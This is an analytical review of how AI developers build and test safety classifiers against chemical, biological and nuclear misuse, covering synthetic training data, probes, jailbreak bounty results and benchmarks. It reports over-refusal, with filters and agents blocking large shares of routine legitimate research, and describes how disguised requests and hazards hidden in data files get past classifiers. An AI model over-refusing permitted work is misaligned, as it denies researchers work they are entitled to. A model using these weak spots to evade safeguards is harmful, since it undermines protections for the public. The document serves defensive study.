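Suppose someone asks about a sensitive laboratory method. A complete protocol might score 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that points to proper training and supervision might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to give the general explanation. A minor policy breach lowers the safety score without reducing it to 0, so the training also distinguishes small mistakes from serious ones.

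Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two otherwise matched models. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, some of them harmless, the two models were about equally safe, but the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale. It was also safer on dual-use prompts in general.

GPT-5 was both safer and more helpful than o3 on the biological prompts. Among the answers that graders judged unsafe, 14.7% of GPT-5's posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 was also newer and more capable in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the training method than the comparison between matched models. For biology, the matched models showed a gain in helpfulness without a clear gain in safety.

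*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more conservative approach. It keeps the line between answering and refusing but steers refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

Safe completions reduce the need for dangerous detail in the requests, but they make training depend more on the grader. Under OpenAI's revised policy on wrongdoing, the test is whether an answer would make harmful action materially easier, for instance by giving procedural steps or troubleshooting help. To apply that test to virology, a grader has to distinguish a general explanation from one that includes the detail an attacker lacks. The model under training also produces some unsafe answers for the grader to score, so dangerous text may exist inside the company even though no person wrote it.

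Human reviewers checked some of the graders' judgements on illicit behaviour, and their ratings broadly agreed with the graders'. But OpenAI chose these reviewers for their record on general knowledge work, which doesn't qualify anyone to spot a crucial step in a virology protocol. If a grader missed such a step, it could give the answer full marks for safety and extra marks for helpfulness, and training would then encourage the model to include the step.

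## How much dangerous detail does a classifier need?

A classifier that reads only requests can be trained on labelled requests, without any dangerous answers. If it reads answers, it also needs examples of dangerous ones. Anthropic has a language model write these, which spares experts from writing recipes, but the training data still contains something close to a recipe.

### Requests are easier to supply than answers

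*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, describes an open-weight classifier that reads only requests. Its training set has about 1.26 million records, which a model generated from 46 written policies with 2,940 subcategories. Across seven public tests, the smaller version missed 9.5% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. Those tests mostly cover everyday harms, so the scores don't measure how well the classifier handles an expert's question about virology.

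A request classifier can also miss an ordinary-looking request that draws a dangerous answer. This can happen when the user hides their purpose or the model offers more than the user asked for. A classifier that reads the answer can catch both cases.

Answer classifiers are harder to train because the danger of an answer depends on how specific it is. If someone asks about a chemical weapon, a model might explain in general terms how the weapon harms people, or it might give working instructions. Both answers use much of the same vocabulary, but a developer may want to block only the instructions. To learn the difference, the classifier needs examples that resemble instructions.

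### How Anthropic builds Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a system with one classifier for requests and one for answers. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. People write a constitution that lists harmful and harmless kinds of content.
2. A helpful-only model writes requests that span these categories, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
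3. Another model removes accidental refusals, which even a helpful-only model sometimes produces. If they stayed in, the classifier might learn to treat refusals as dangerous answers.
4. Models paraphrase and translate the examples and add known kinds of disguise, so that the classifier sees the same content in many forms.
5. The developers add a pool of harmless requests and answers, which they collected from contractors instead of users.
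6. They fine-tune language models on the result and set the score above which the system blocks.

Sharma and colleagues published their constitution for chemical weapons. The harmful part is short and covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, and evading the controls on them. It relies on the public schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention for its list of chemicals. The harmless part includes school chemistry, common medicines and water purification. It also includes unrelated crimes such as fraud, because this classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons.

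A list like this adds very little to what an attacker could already find. If a new threat appears, the developers can quickly add a category and generate new examples, without asking specialists to write another few thousand answers.

Training the answer classifier involves an extra difficulty, because users see an answer while the model is still writing it. The classifier has to judge each answer before it is complete, so it gives a new score after every token. In simplified form, its training minimises

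loss = *λ* × next-token loss + sum over positions *t* of BCE(*y*, *p*ₜ)

Here *y* is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and *p*ₜ is the classifier's estimate, after *t* tokens, of the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. BCE is binary cross-entropy, which penalizes wrong estimates more heavily when they are confident. The next-token loss, weighted by *λ*, limits how much the model's general language ability changes.

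The classifier therefore has to find where an answer becomes dangerous, although the labels only describe whole answers. It seems to do this fairly well. The system blocked 96.7% of 10,000 answers to disguised requests about chemical weapons. That figure includes the 1.17% of all answers that the classifier stopped only after harmful information had appeared.

### The dangerous detail moves into machine-written data

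For this project, nobody at Anthropic had to write instructions for making a chemical weapon, but the helpful-only model had to write answers that resemble them. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026) shows more clearly what such data contains. Martin and Roger built two sets of about 50,000 conversations each, one on chemical weapons, using Sharma and colleagues' constitution, and one on cyberattacks.

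In their pipeline, a helpful-only model invents 10 user personas and 200 scenarios, then writes up to 15 short dialogues for each combination of persona, scenario and category. In the harmful dialogues, the assistant deliberately complies and supplies the harmful content. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the resulting 53,333 dialogues, and filtering removed about one in eight, leaving 46,623.

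The grading covered six yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a dialogue broke the constitution and whether the user had a legitimate purpose. None covered technical accuracy, so a file like this could contain thousands of plausible instructions with an unknown number of mistakes.

The mistakes make the file less useful as a manual to someone who steals it. Sharma and colleagues argue that non-experts need reliably accurate information because they can't tell which steps are wrong. But the file would still be dangerous, since an expert could correct it and a non-expert might find that enough of it was right. The file therefore needs the same protection as answers that people wrote.

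The helpful-only model needs even more protection than the file, because anyone who stole it could generate the file again and get answers to any other question. Generating a training set adds less risk if the developer already keeps such a model for other purposes. Machine-written data also means fewer people have to know dangerous things, which addresses Bostrom's "knowing-too-much hazard".

A few wrong details in the training examples probably matter little to the classifier, because an instruction with the wrong quantity looks much like one with the right quantity. The problem is worse when the helpful-only model lacks any real knowledge of a topic. The examples it generates could all be wrong in the same way, and the classifier might miss a correct answer from a newer model with more accurate knowledge because that answer looks too different.

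The style of synthetic examples can also mislead a classifier. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), which tests a way of generating harmful examples for safety classifiers, warns that a classifier can overfit to quirks such as unusual length or lack of variety and then fail on real content. It recommends testing these classifiers on an independent collection of real harmful material. Synthetic data can therefore reduce how much real material a developer needs for training, but the developer still needs some for testing.

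Labels can be wrong too. Sharma and colleagues used automated attacks to generate more training data for an early version. In a later version, they left out the supposedly harmless examples from this source because those examples were too close to the harmful categories and made the labels less reliable.

### More data, larger models and better detection

Sharma and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku classifiers on subsets of this data of different sizes and found that detection improved substantially with more data. Adding more kinds of paraphrase and disguise generally helped too. In a separate comparison of five model sizes, larger classifiers were consistently better, and the larger request classifiers also lost less accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of disguise.

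The main automated test used ten questions about chemical weapons, disguised in many different ways. Of 5,681 attempts using disguises that were not in the training data, the system with classifiers blocked 95%, while the same model with only its ordinary safety training blocked 14%. This is strong evidence that the classifiers can recognize disguised requests in unfamiliar wording, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar hazards, because all the attempts came from ten questions within the subject that the constitution describes.

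Another comparison bears more directly on how much dangerous detail the training data needs. Sharma and colleagues took a sample of attempts from people who had been trying to break an earlier prototype and ran them against different versions of the system:

| Protection | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None (helpful-only model) | about 16% |
| Ordinary safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and a request classifier | 2% |
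| Safety training, a request classifier and an answer classifier | 0.5% |

The request classifier did most of the blocking, so a developer who refused to generate any dangerous answers might still get much of the protection. But the people who wrote these attempts were facing both classifiers. Against a request classifier alone, they would probably have concentrated on requests that look harmless, and more attempts might have succeeded.

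The prototype was impractical because it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The later chemical-weapons version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations, though by more on chemistry questions. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

The drop from 44% to 0.38% exaggerates the progress, because the prototype covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader constitution, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%, still a very large improvement. This version also stopped more of the earlier attempts than the prototype had, but the attackers hadn't had a chance to adapt to it, so some of that advantage might disappear.

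### Ten questions in place of the real ones

Anthropic had people attack the prototype, a much harder test than an automated one. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked across a whole set of questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the prototype.

For the test, the team chose ten proxy questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and judged that these questions were not information hazards. Giving hundreds of outsiders a list of the most dangerous questions in biology and chemistry would have been an attention hazard.

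Scoring the answers still required dangerous detail. The team generated a checklist of key information from a helpful-only model's answers to each question. An attack succeeded on a question if the answer earned at least half the checklist score of a typical helpful-only answer. The questions were safe enough to share, but the answer key was again machine-written material that could be both hazardous and wrong.

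None of the 113 reports contained successful answers to all ten questions. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report contained more than five, and no participant had more than six across all their reports. Sharma and colleagues think even these figures overstate what attackers learned, because the checklists sometimes credited general knowledge.

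Only 4 reports succeeded on the hardest question, while more than 30 succeeded on the easiest. The headline result therefore depended on which questions the team chose. If all ten had been as easy as the easiest, someone might well have succeeded on every one, while ten as hard as the hardest would have made the system look almost unbreakable.

Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered. Such questions make the test more informative but are more hazardous to hand out. The programme's results don't show whether its ten questions were easier or harder than the ones it avoided, because nobody tested those in the same way.

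This uncertainty carries over into their estimate of real-world benefit. They imagine a weapon project as a series of steps, each of which an attacker completes with a 95% chance if the model gives full help and a 50% chance if it gives half the detail. They then assume, from their most successful participant, that an attacker gets full help 60% of the time and partial help otherwise. The average chance of completing a step is then

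0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

instead of 0.95. Over 50 steps, they estimate that this would reduce the chance of finishing by a factor of roughly 100,000. They call the model illustrative, and it does leave out a lot. It treats the steps as independent and equally difficult, and it doesn't let attackers recover from mistakes by asking again. It also assumes that success on ten substitute questions is a fair guide to success on the real steps, which seems doubtful when success varied so much among the substitutes.

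### Reading the answer together with the request

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reported weaknesses in the original design. Some answers are dangerous only in light of the request, so a classifier that reads answers in isolation can miss them. The paper's exchange classifier reads the request, then the answer as the model writes it.

Paid attackers tested four systems, this time with eight target questions. An attack counted as a serious breach if it got answers to more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

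| System | Serious breaches | Production traffic refused | Cost relative to the older design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then a probe combined with a larger classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

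Each newer system had so few breaches that its advantage over the older design could be partly luck. Together they had 8 breaches in about 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the older design's rate, which is stronger evidence of an improvement. The comparison is imperfect because the team changed half the questions and the payments partway through. Experts outside the bounty programme also eventually found attacks that worked generally against the third system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

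Cunningham and colleagues contrast the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. But their own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of that difference came from changes other than the new architecture. The final system's main advantage is that it stops more attacks for far less money.

Cunningham and colleagues made their exchange classifier by letting their standard request classifier read the answers as well, and it worked without special training. This suggests that a model can learn much of what it needs to recognise dangerous answers by training on dangerous requests. It isn't proof, because requests often arrive partway through a conversation. The 2025 request classifier was instructed to judge both sides of the dialogue, so the training data may have included dangerous answers from earlier turns.

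### Probes can learn from less data

The final system's first stage is a probe on the protected model's activations. In its simplest form, a probe computes

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

where *a* is the list of activations at one token, *w* and *b* are numbers that the probe learns, and σ turns the result into a probability. The protected model has already done the work of interpreting the text, so the probe costs almost nothing to run. In the final system, it reads everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier.

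Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on about a quarter of the available data and found that more didn't help, whereas the fine-tuned classifiers in the 2025 work kept improving with more data. The probe nearly matched a classifier the team had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the two worked better together than either did alone. If probes are good enough, a developer may need to generate and store far fewer dangerous examples.

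He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, tested probes on biology and chemistry. A model generated all of their chemistry training data, "without relying on human-authored sensitive data". It split Sharma and colleagues' constitution into rules and combined each rule with different personas and situations. For each combination, it wrote one request for forbidden information and one legitimate question on a related topic. The paper describes this set as single requests and doesn't mention dangerous answers.

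The probe also uses a different scoring rule, which makes it less likely to react to one alarming word. It averages its scores over windows of 16 tokens and then takes the mean of the *K* highest windows:

score = (*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*_K) ÷ *K*

With *K* set to 8, a single technical term can't easily push the score over the threshold, because several parts of the text have to look suspicious.

He and colleagues tested the chemistry probe on 895 dangerous items from Sharma and colleagues' red-teaming challenges, mixed with harmless science questions. They report an AUROC (the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one) of 98.7% on Llama 3.1 8B and about 96% on two other small models. Machine-written requests with little detail were evidently enough to train a probe that could recognise attacks by real people.

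A safeguard can have an excellent AUROC and still be unusable, because developers can tolerate very few false alarms. A stricter version of AUROC covers only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and gives extra weight to the lowest. On this measure, the Llama chemistry probe scored 76.3%, still higher than a fine-tuned classifier's 66.4%.

The biology results depended heavily on the test. The Llama probe scored 96.0% on the stricter measure when the harmless items were ordinary chats, but only 68.3% when both the harmful and the harmless items were conversations about biology. Dangerous detail ought to matter most in the second test, where the probe has to tell forbidden biology from permitted biology. A developer who tested only against everyday chats would have missed this weakness.

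### Fewer examples, or safer ones

Other studies have measured how few examples a probe can learn from, though not on the subject of weapons. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on between 10 and 590 machine-written conversations. One set had to recognise replies that could lead to someone's injury. With a detailed description of the conversations to expect, most of these probes stopped improving noticeably between 110 and 350 examples.

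Checkervarty fitted a curve to each probe's accuracy:

*A*(*n*) = *L* + (*U* − *L*) ÷ (1 + (*n* ÷ *m*)^−*k*)

where *n* is the number of examples, *L* and *U* are the starting and final levels, *k* sets how steeply the curve rises, and *m* is the number of examples that gives half the total gain. For any one kind of conversation, *m* was typically only 7 to 11. Probes needed more data mainly when a concept covered several kinds of conversation and learning one kind didn't help with the others.

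If weapons data behaves similarly, developers should spread a small number of examples over many categories instead of generating thousands for each. That would reduce the amount of dangerous text, but protection would depend more on the constitution, because a category its writers forgot might get little.

Developers could also start from a few real examples. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty using as few as 1 to 10 positive examples. Adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples improved the probes, even though this made the classes very unbalanced. In the spam task, adding a modest number of model-written positives helped about as much as doubling the real ones. Adding 10 or 20 times as many made the probes worse, apparently because they began to pick up the writing model's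 style.

For weapons, this would mean keeping a handful of expert-checked dangerous answers under strict security and contrasting them with plenty of ordinary science. The numbers may not hold for weapons, because spam is far easier to recognise than a crucial step in a laboratory protocol.

A more radical option is to train the classifier on a less hazardous subject. Martin and Roger trained a classifier on cyberattacks, then tested it on detecting AI agents that were taking dangerous actions nobody had requested. Its performance improved 75% as much as that of a classifier trained directly on the agents' transcripts. A classifier can therefore offer protection in a neighbouring subject without training on examples from it.

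The same classifier also began to flag chemical harms and misinformation when its instructions asked only about cyberattacks. Martin and Roger largely corrected this over-flagging with further training on ordinary instructions. The over-flagging shows only that the classifier recognises openly harmful chemistry as harmful. They didn't report whether it could separate dangerous from legitimate chemistry on the same topic, which a weapons classifier has to do, so the result doesn't show that developers can avoid writing chemical data.

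### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have varied the level of dangerous detail in a classifier's training data while holding the amount of data fixed. Sharma and colleagues varied the amount of data, the size of the classifier and the number of disguises. Checkervarty varied how fully the prompts described the expected conversations, which is a different kind of detail, and did not use biological or chemical weapons data. Developers therefore don't know whether they need complete dangerous answers to train a classifier, or use them only because a helpful-only model can easily generate them.

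A direct test would train otherwise identical classifiers on several versions of the same dataset:

| Version | What the dangerous examples contain |
|---|---|
| Requests only | A dangerous request and no answer |
| Outline | An answer with the structure and tone of instructions, but no usable specifics |
| Altered | A full-length answer in which the important specifics are wrong |
| Complete | The helpful-only model's answer without changes |

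Every version would cover the same topics with the same number of examples, and answers would be the same length in the three versions that include them. The harmless data would also stay the same, except that the researchers would have to edit some harmless answers in the same way as the dangerous ones, because a classifier could otherwise do well in training by detecting the edits. The researchers would then set each classifier to the same false-positive rate on difficult harmless science and compare how many truly dangerous answers each one caught.

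The test answers would have to be real enough for experts to confirm that they were dangerous, so only a few people could see them. Researchers would need only about 430 answers per classifier to distinguish one that catches 90% of dangerous answers from one that catches 95%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing every classifier on the same answers might reduce that number.

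Existing evidence gives some reason to expect outlines to do fairly well. Cunningham and colleagues' request classifier could also judge answers, and He and colleagues' probe learned from requests. But Sharma and colleagues found that even checklists based on complete answers sometimes failed to separate general knowledge from usable instructions. A classifier that has never seen the specifics could easily be worse at this. An average over all dangerous answers might hide the loss, so the researchers should report results separately for the most specific answers.

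A first test could avoid weapons. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge in their filtering experiments, and the same approach would work here. Researchers could treat one family of harmless medical procedures as forbidden, write all four versions openly, and let anyone repeat the test. If outlines failed even there, developers would have little reason to trust them for weapons. If they worked, a developer that already holds complete answers could run the secure version at modest extra cost.

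## What do these safeguards miss, and how much real material is needed to check them?

A safeguard can score well on a test made of substitutes and still miss real hazards, especially if the training data and the test came from the same source. In biology tasks where the danger lies in an attached data file, leading AI systems and open-weight classifiers often miss it, although nobody has shown that training on substitutes is the cause. Checking a safeguard takes much less real material than training one. A few hundred items can be enough, and developers can use them without sharing them.

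### Why a good test score can mislead

Suppose that a share *u* of the hazards that matter are of kinds that nobody put in the data. The share of all hazards that a safeguard catches is then

overall detection = (1 − *u*) × *d*₁ + *u* × *d*₂

where *d*₁ is the detection rate for the kinds of hazard in the data and *d*₂ is the rate for the rest. A test from the same source as the training data measures only *d*₁. If *d*₁ is 95%, *d*₂ is 20% and *u* is a quarter, the safeguard really catches about 76% of hazards, but the test gives 95%. Adding more questions of the same kind only makes the 95% more precise.

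This can easily happen when one team writes both sets. For *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) trained an open classifier on 86,759 items, about 87% of them machine-written, and took their 1,725 test items from the same synthetic data. Three people then labelled each test item, which can correct mistakes but can't add a topic that the generating process left out. The team also used ten public benchmarks, which helps, though these mostly cover everyday harms.

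A related problem arises when training and test examples share vocabulary. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes training data for another open classifier, Qwen3Guard. The team chose keywords for each kind of harm and had models write requests around them. They also wrote matched pairs, such as a request to make a bomb and a request to make a cake, so that the classifier wouldn't learn to treat "make" as dangerous. But a classifier can still get that pair right just by spotting the word "bomb". A test written around the same keywords would reward a classifier for spotting them, and it would contain few dangerous requests that avoid them.

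Machine-written text may also have a style that a classifier can learn to recognise. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) guarded against this when they tested a classifier for the French company Mistral. They drew up a separate list of harms for the test and generated the examples with different language models from the ones that wrote the training data. Shieldstral got an F1 score of 91.3% on this test, compared with 88.7% on a validation set from the same models as the training data. Changing the models did not visibly reduce performance, but both sets consisted of harmless text that a language model had rewritten, so neither can show how the classifier would handle a real virologist's question.

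Shieldstral scored 93.6% on weapons of mass destruction, with negative examples drawn from the neighbouring category of conventional weapons. The test therefore measures whether a classifier can tell text about weapons of mass destruction from text about ordinary weapons, but a developer with scientists among its users needs to know whether it can tell weapons work from virology.

Most of these tests also consist of a single request, sometimes with an answer. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, may receive an ordinary-looking request and encounter the hazard only after opening and analysing a file. A classifier that reads only the opening request cannot detect that hazard, however good its training data.

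### When the hazard is in the data file

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) is a test built around this situation. Fourteen subject experts wrote its 107 tasks, which are of two kinds. Most come with data files.

The 61 routine tasks come from published research and often contain alarming words. In one of the two public examples, the task is to design molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as someone developing an antivenom might. The 46 red-team tasks are fictional requests for something hazardous, written in ordinary language. In the other public example, the task is to help produce a protein from an attached sequence file. The protein is a toxin, which an agent can discover only by examining the sequence.

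The team ran 16 configurations, each combining a model from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI with software that lets it act as an agent. Each configuration attempted every task three times. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on tasks with concealed hazards. Nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. The difference grew with the task's biosafety level (the strictness of the laboratory precautions it would need) up to level 3, but there were too few level 4 tasks to tell whether the trend continued.

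Most refusals came from the provider's filter, which can block a request before the model reasons about it. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model declined another 4%.

Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters react to wording. The better evidence for this is that refusals were more common on the harmless set, which contains the alarming words. Wintermute and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.91 between the configurations' refusal rates on the two sets, but this isn't strong evidence, because a provider that is stricter about biology would refuse more of both. The 16 configurations are also far from independent, since half of them use Anthropic models.

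However, the experts designed the tasks to produce that contrast. They wrote the red-team tasks to avoid obvious warning terms and chose routine work that tends to include them. The result shows that the filters can fail badly when a task's wording misrepresents its danger, but not how often they fail in ordinary use, where people asking for something dangerous may well say so. Wintermute and colleagues also don't claim that an ideal agent would accept every routine task, since developers can reasonably set different limits on dual-use work.

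The team also tried asking agents to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and the Grok models then correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13%. To count as correct, an agent also had to name a risk that a human reviewer had identified. The gain is small, and the change may have made the models more likely to refuse tasks in general. In one configuration, GPT-5.5's own refusals of routine tasks reached 20%. The filters had blocked so many tasks that few were left for testing the models themselves, and the team calls these estimates preliminary.

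About a tenth of the 5,136 runs produced no usable result. The team counted these as not blocked, so the true refusal rates could be somewhat higher.

### Open classifiers on the same kind of task

Providers keep their filters secret, so outsiders can't tell which part of a system missed a hazard. LatchBio, a biology software company whose staff helped create the benchmark, therefore ran six openly available classifiers on 33 of the red-team tasks and 40 of the routine ones. The results appear in a company post, *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, but not in the benchmark paper. LatchBio sells audits and adversarial testing of AI models, according to its page *Latch Biosecurity*, so it has a commercial interest in showing that existing safeguards are inadequate.

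The classifiers can't open files, so the testers pasted the data into the text. They ran each task three times and took the majority verdict. Two of the classifiers, Shieldstral and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, accept a written policy, and the testers gave them one about biological weapons. The others used their built-in categories.

| Classifier | Concealed hazards caught | Routine tasks blocked | What its makers say about its training |
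|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% | Data from earlier Llama Guard models plus additions; one of 14 categories names biological weapons |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% | Trained to reason from a policy that the user supplies |
| Shieldstral, at its strictest setting | 24% | More than half | 54.1 million samples; one of 73 categories covers indiscriminate weapons |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% | General content-safety data, if this was version 3.5 |
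| Qwen3Guard | Not stated | 35% | 1.19 million samples; weapons fall under a general category of violence |
| WildGuard | Not stated | 28% | 86,759 items in 13 categories of general harm |

The details for Llama Guard 4 come from a model card that NVIDIA hosts, and those for Nemotron come from NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026). LatchBio doesn't say which version of Nemotron it tested. It reports an overall accuracy of roughly 28% for Nemotron, but catching 9% of 33 hazards and accepting 88% of 40 routine tasks works out to about 52%.

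None of the classifiers did well. Llama Guard 4 caught the most hazards, but it also blocked more than half of the legitimate research. The 21-point difference between those rates could be chance, since there were only 73 tasks. Llama Guard 4 also seemed to catch hazards for the wrong reasons. Over the repeated runs, it applied its indiscriminate weapons category to routine tasks 34 times and to hazardous ones 3 times. It usually labeled the real hazards it caught as code interpreter abuse, perhaps because the text contained a data file.

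Shieldstral's average danger score was 0.072 for routine tasks and 0.005 for concealed hazards. Its AUROC was 0.41, where 0.5 would mean guessing. The safer conclusion is that Shieldstral couldn't distinguish the two kinds of task, because with so few tasks, random guessing could easily score 0.41. LatchBio instead interprets the result as showing that the classifier ranks them backwards.

Results on machine-written tests look very different. On the weapons of mass destruction category in Calvi and colleagues' test, a version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 96.6% and Llama Guard 4 scored 67.8%. On the concealed hazards, however, Llama Guard 4 caught three times as many as gpt-oss-safeguard. A developer who chose between them using only the machine-written test would not have seen this reversal.

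### Did the substitutes cause the misses?

The test doesn't show whether substitute training data caused these failures. Judging by their published descriptions, most of the classifiers were trained on little specialist biology, hazardous or harmless. LatchBio acknowledges that the tasks were unlike some classifiers' training data. Results from a classifier trained mostly on hate speech and fraud can't show how well one trained on good biological proxies would do.

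The classifiers may also have been unable to recognise the hazard. A human expert would normally use software to identify a long genetic sequence, but these classifiers had no tools. Some couldn't process the input properly. WildGuard, for example, sometimes responded to a sequence by repeating the same phrase or printing invented genetic letters.

The gpt-oss-safeguard results suggest that better examples might not be enough. This classifier's written reasoning discussed dual-use risk in most of its runs, but it still classified the task as harmless in 84% of runs on hazardous tasks. In one case it accepted the stated purpose of crop improvement without doing the analysis that would have exposed the problem. On hazardous tasks, the median length of its reasoning was 343 words in correct runs and 141 words in incorrect ones. Longer reasoning may have helped, or the classifier may have written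 more after it detected something odd.

LatchBio later reported a much better result in *Analyzing Grok 4.6 safeguards*. Grok 4.6 refused more than half of the concealed hazards and completed more than half of the routine tasks. No other model LatchBio tested had done both. Nearly all the refusals came from the model's own reasoning about the biology, such as detecting a conflict between a file's contents and the stated purpose. The post gives no exact rates. It also doesn't describe xAI's training data, so the improvement could have come from a more capable model, better safety data or both.

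To find out whether training on proxies causes safeguards to miss real hazards, researchers would need to train one copy of a capable model on proxies and another on expert-written hazards. They would then give both copies the same tools and test them on concealed hazards that neither had seen. No published study appears to have done this.

### The nuclear classifier

Nuclear safeguards are harder for a private developer to test, because governments classify much of the knowledge a good test would need. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

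In April 2024, NNSA experts began testing whether they could get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet, and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a top-secret computing environment. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in such an environment. The arrangement let people with the relevant clearance ask questions that Anthropic's staff could not see.

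After about a year, the two organisations started building a classifier, which they announced in August 2025. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes the process:

1. NNSA used what it had learned from the testing to write a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that it could share with Anthropic.
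2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that reads conversations in real time.
3. Anthropic generated hundreds of synthetic test prompts, some harmful and some harmless, starting from example prompts that NNSA had supplied.
4. Anthropic ran the classifier on them and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the right labels.
5. Anthropic refined the classifier with NNSA's feedback, and they repeated the cycle.

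NNSA therefore contributed the indicators, some example prompts and its judgement of the results. Anthropic's account doesn't mention any classified weapons information being shared. Using synthetic prompts also let Anthropic avoid showing its users' conversations to a government agency. The test set had more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

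The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2% correctly. These figures are enough to work out roughly how many prompts of each kind there were. If *h* is the share of harmful prompts, and all the errors were missed harmful ones, then

1 − 0.962 = *h* × (1 − 0.948)

so *h* is about 0.73. In a set of 300, only about 80 prompts would have been harmless.

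The classifier produced no false positives on 80 prompts, but its true false-positive rate could still be nearly 4%. When a test of *n* items finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3 ÷ *n* at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, most of the classifier's flags would be mistakes, because dangerous conversations are rare.

Anthropic then ran the classifier on a percentage of real Claude traffic, where it did produce false positives. News from the Middle East had led more people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those conversations. Anthropic caught the mistakes with a second system that summarises several flagged conversations together, which gives more context. Anthropic says that real conversations are often ambiguous in ways that synthetic data doesn't capture well.

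The classifier also caught some deliberately harmful prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. This is useful evidence because the prompts didn't come from the NNSA test set. But Anthropic doesn't say how many there were or whether the classifier missed any, and it gives no error rates for real traffic. Reviewing flagged conversations can reveal false positives, but to find the misses, someone would have to review the conversations the classifier didn't flag.

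NNSA's indicators and examples shaped both the classifier and its synthetic test. If the agency left something off the shareable list because it was too sensitive, the classifier might not recognise it and the test might not include it. NNSA could check for this by running the classifier on a classified set in its own secure environment and telling Anthropic only the score. Anthropic doesn't say in its account whether this happened.

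### Checking against real material without spreading it

Developers and their partners can test a safeguard on sensitive material while limiting who sees it. They can use a private hold-out set, as Li and colleagues did with WMDP's 122 withheld questions. Similarly, Wintermute and colleagues publish two of their 107 tasks and restrict access to the rest. The owner of such a set can run the tests and report only rates, as Marshall and colleagues do with their biology refusal test, BioTIER.

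How large the set must be depends on what the developer wants to claim. If a safeguard catches every one of *n* hazardous items, the highest miss rate *m* that still fits the result comes from

(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05

The required numbers are fairly small:

| Claim about the miss rate | Hazardous items needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 |
| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 1% | 299 |

By this measure, a perfect result on BioSecBench-Refusal's 46 hazardous tasks would show only that the miss rate on similar tasks is below about 6%. A developer who wanted to rule out a 5% miss rate separately in each of 20 categories would need nearly 1,200 items, which is still far fewer than the tens of thousands of examples that developers generate to train a classifier.

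The calculation assumes that the test items are a random sample of what attackers will ask. Attackers look for weaknesses and keep using the ones they find, so a safeguard that misses 1% of test items could fail every time against someone who has found the kind of request it misses. Besides a fixed set of questions, developers need skilled people to search for those failures.

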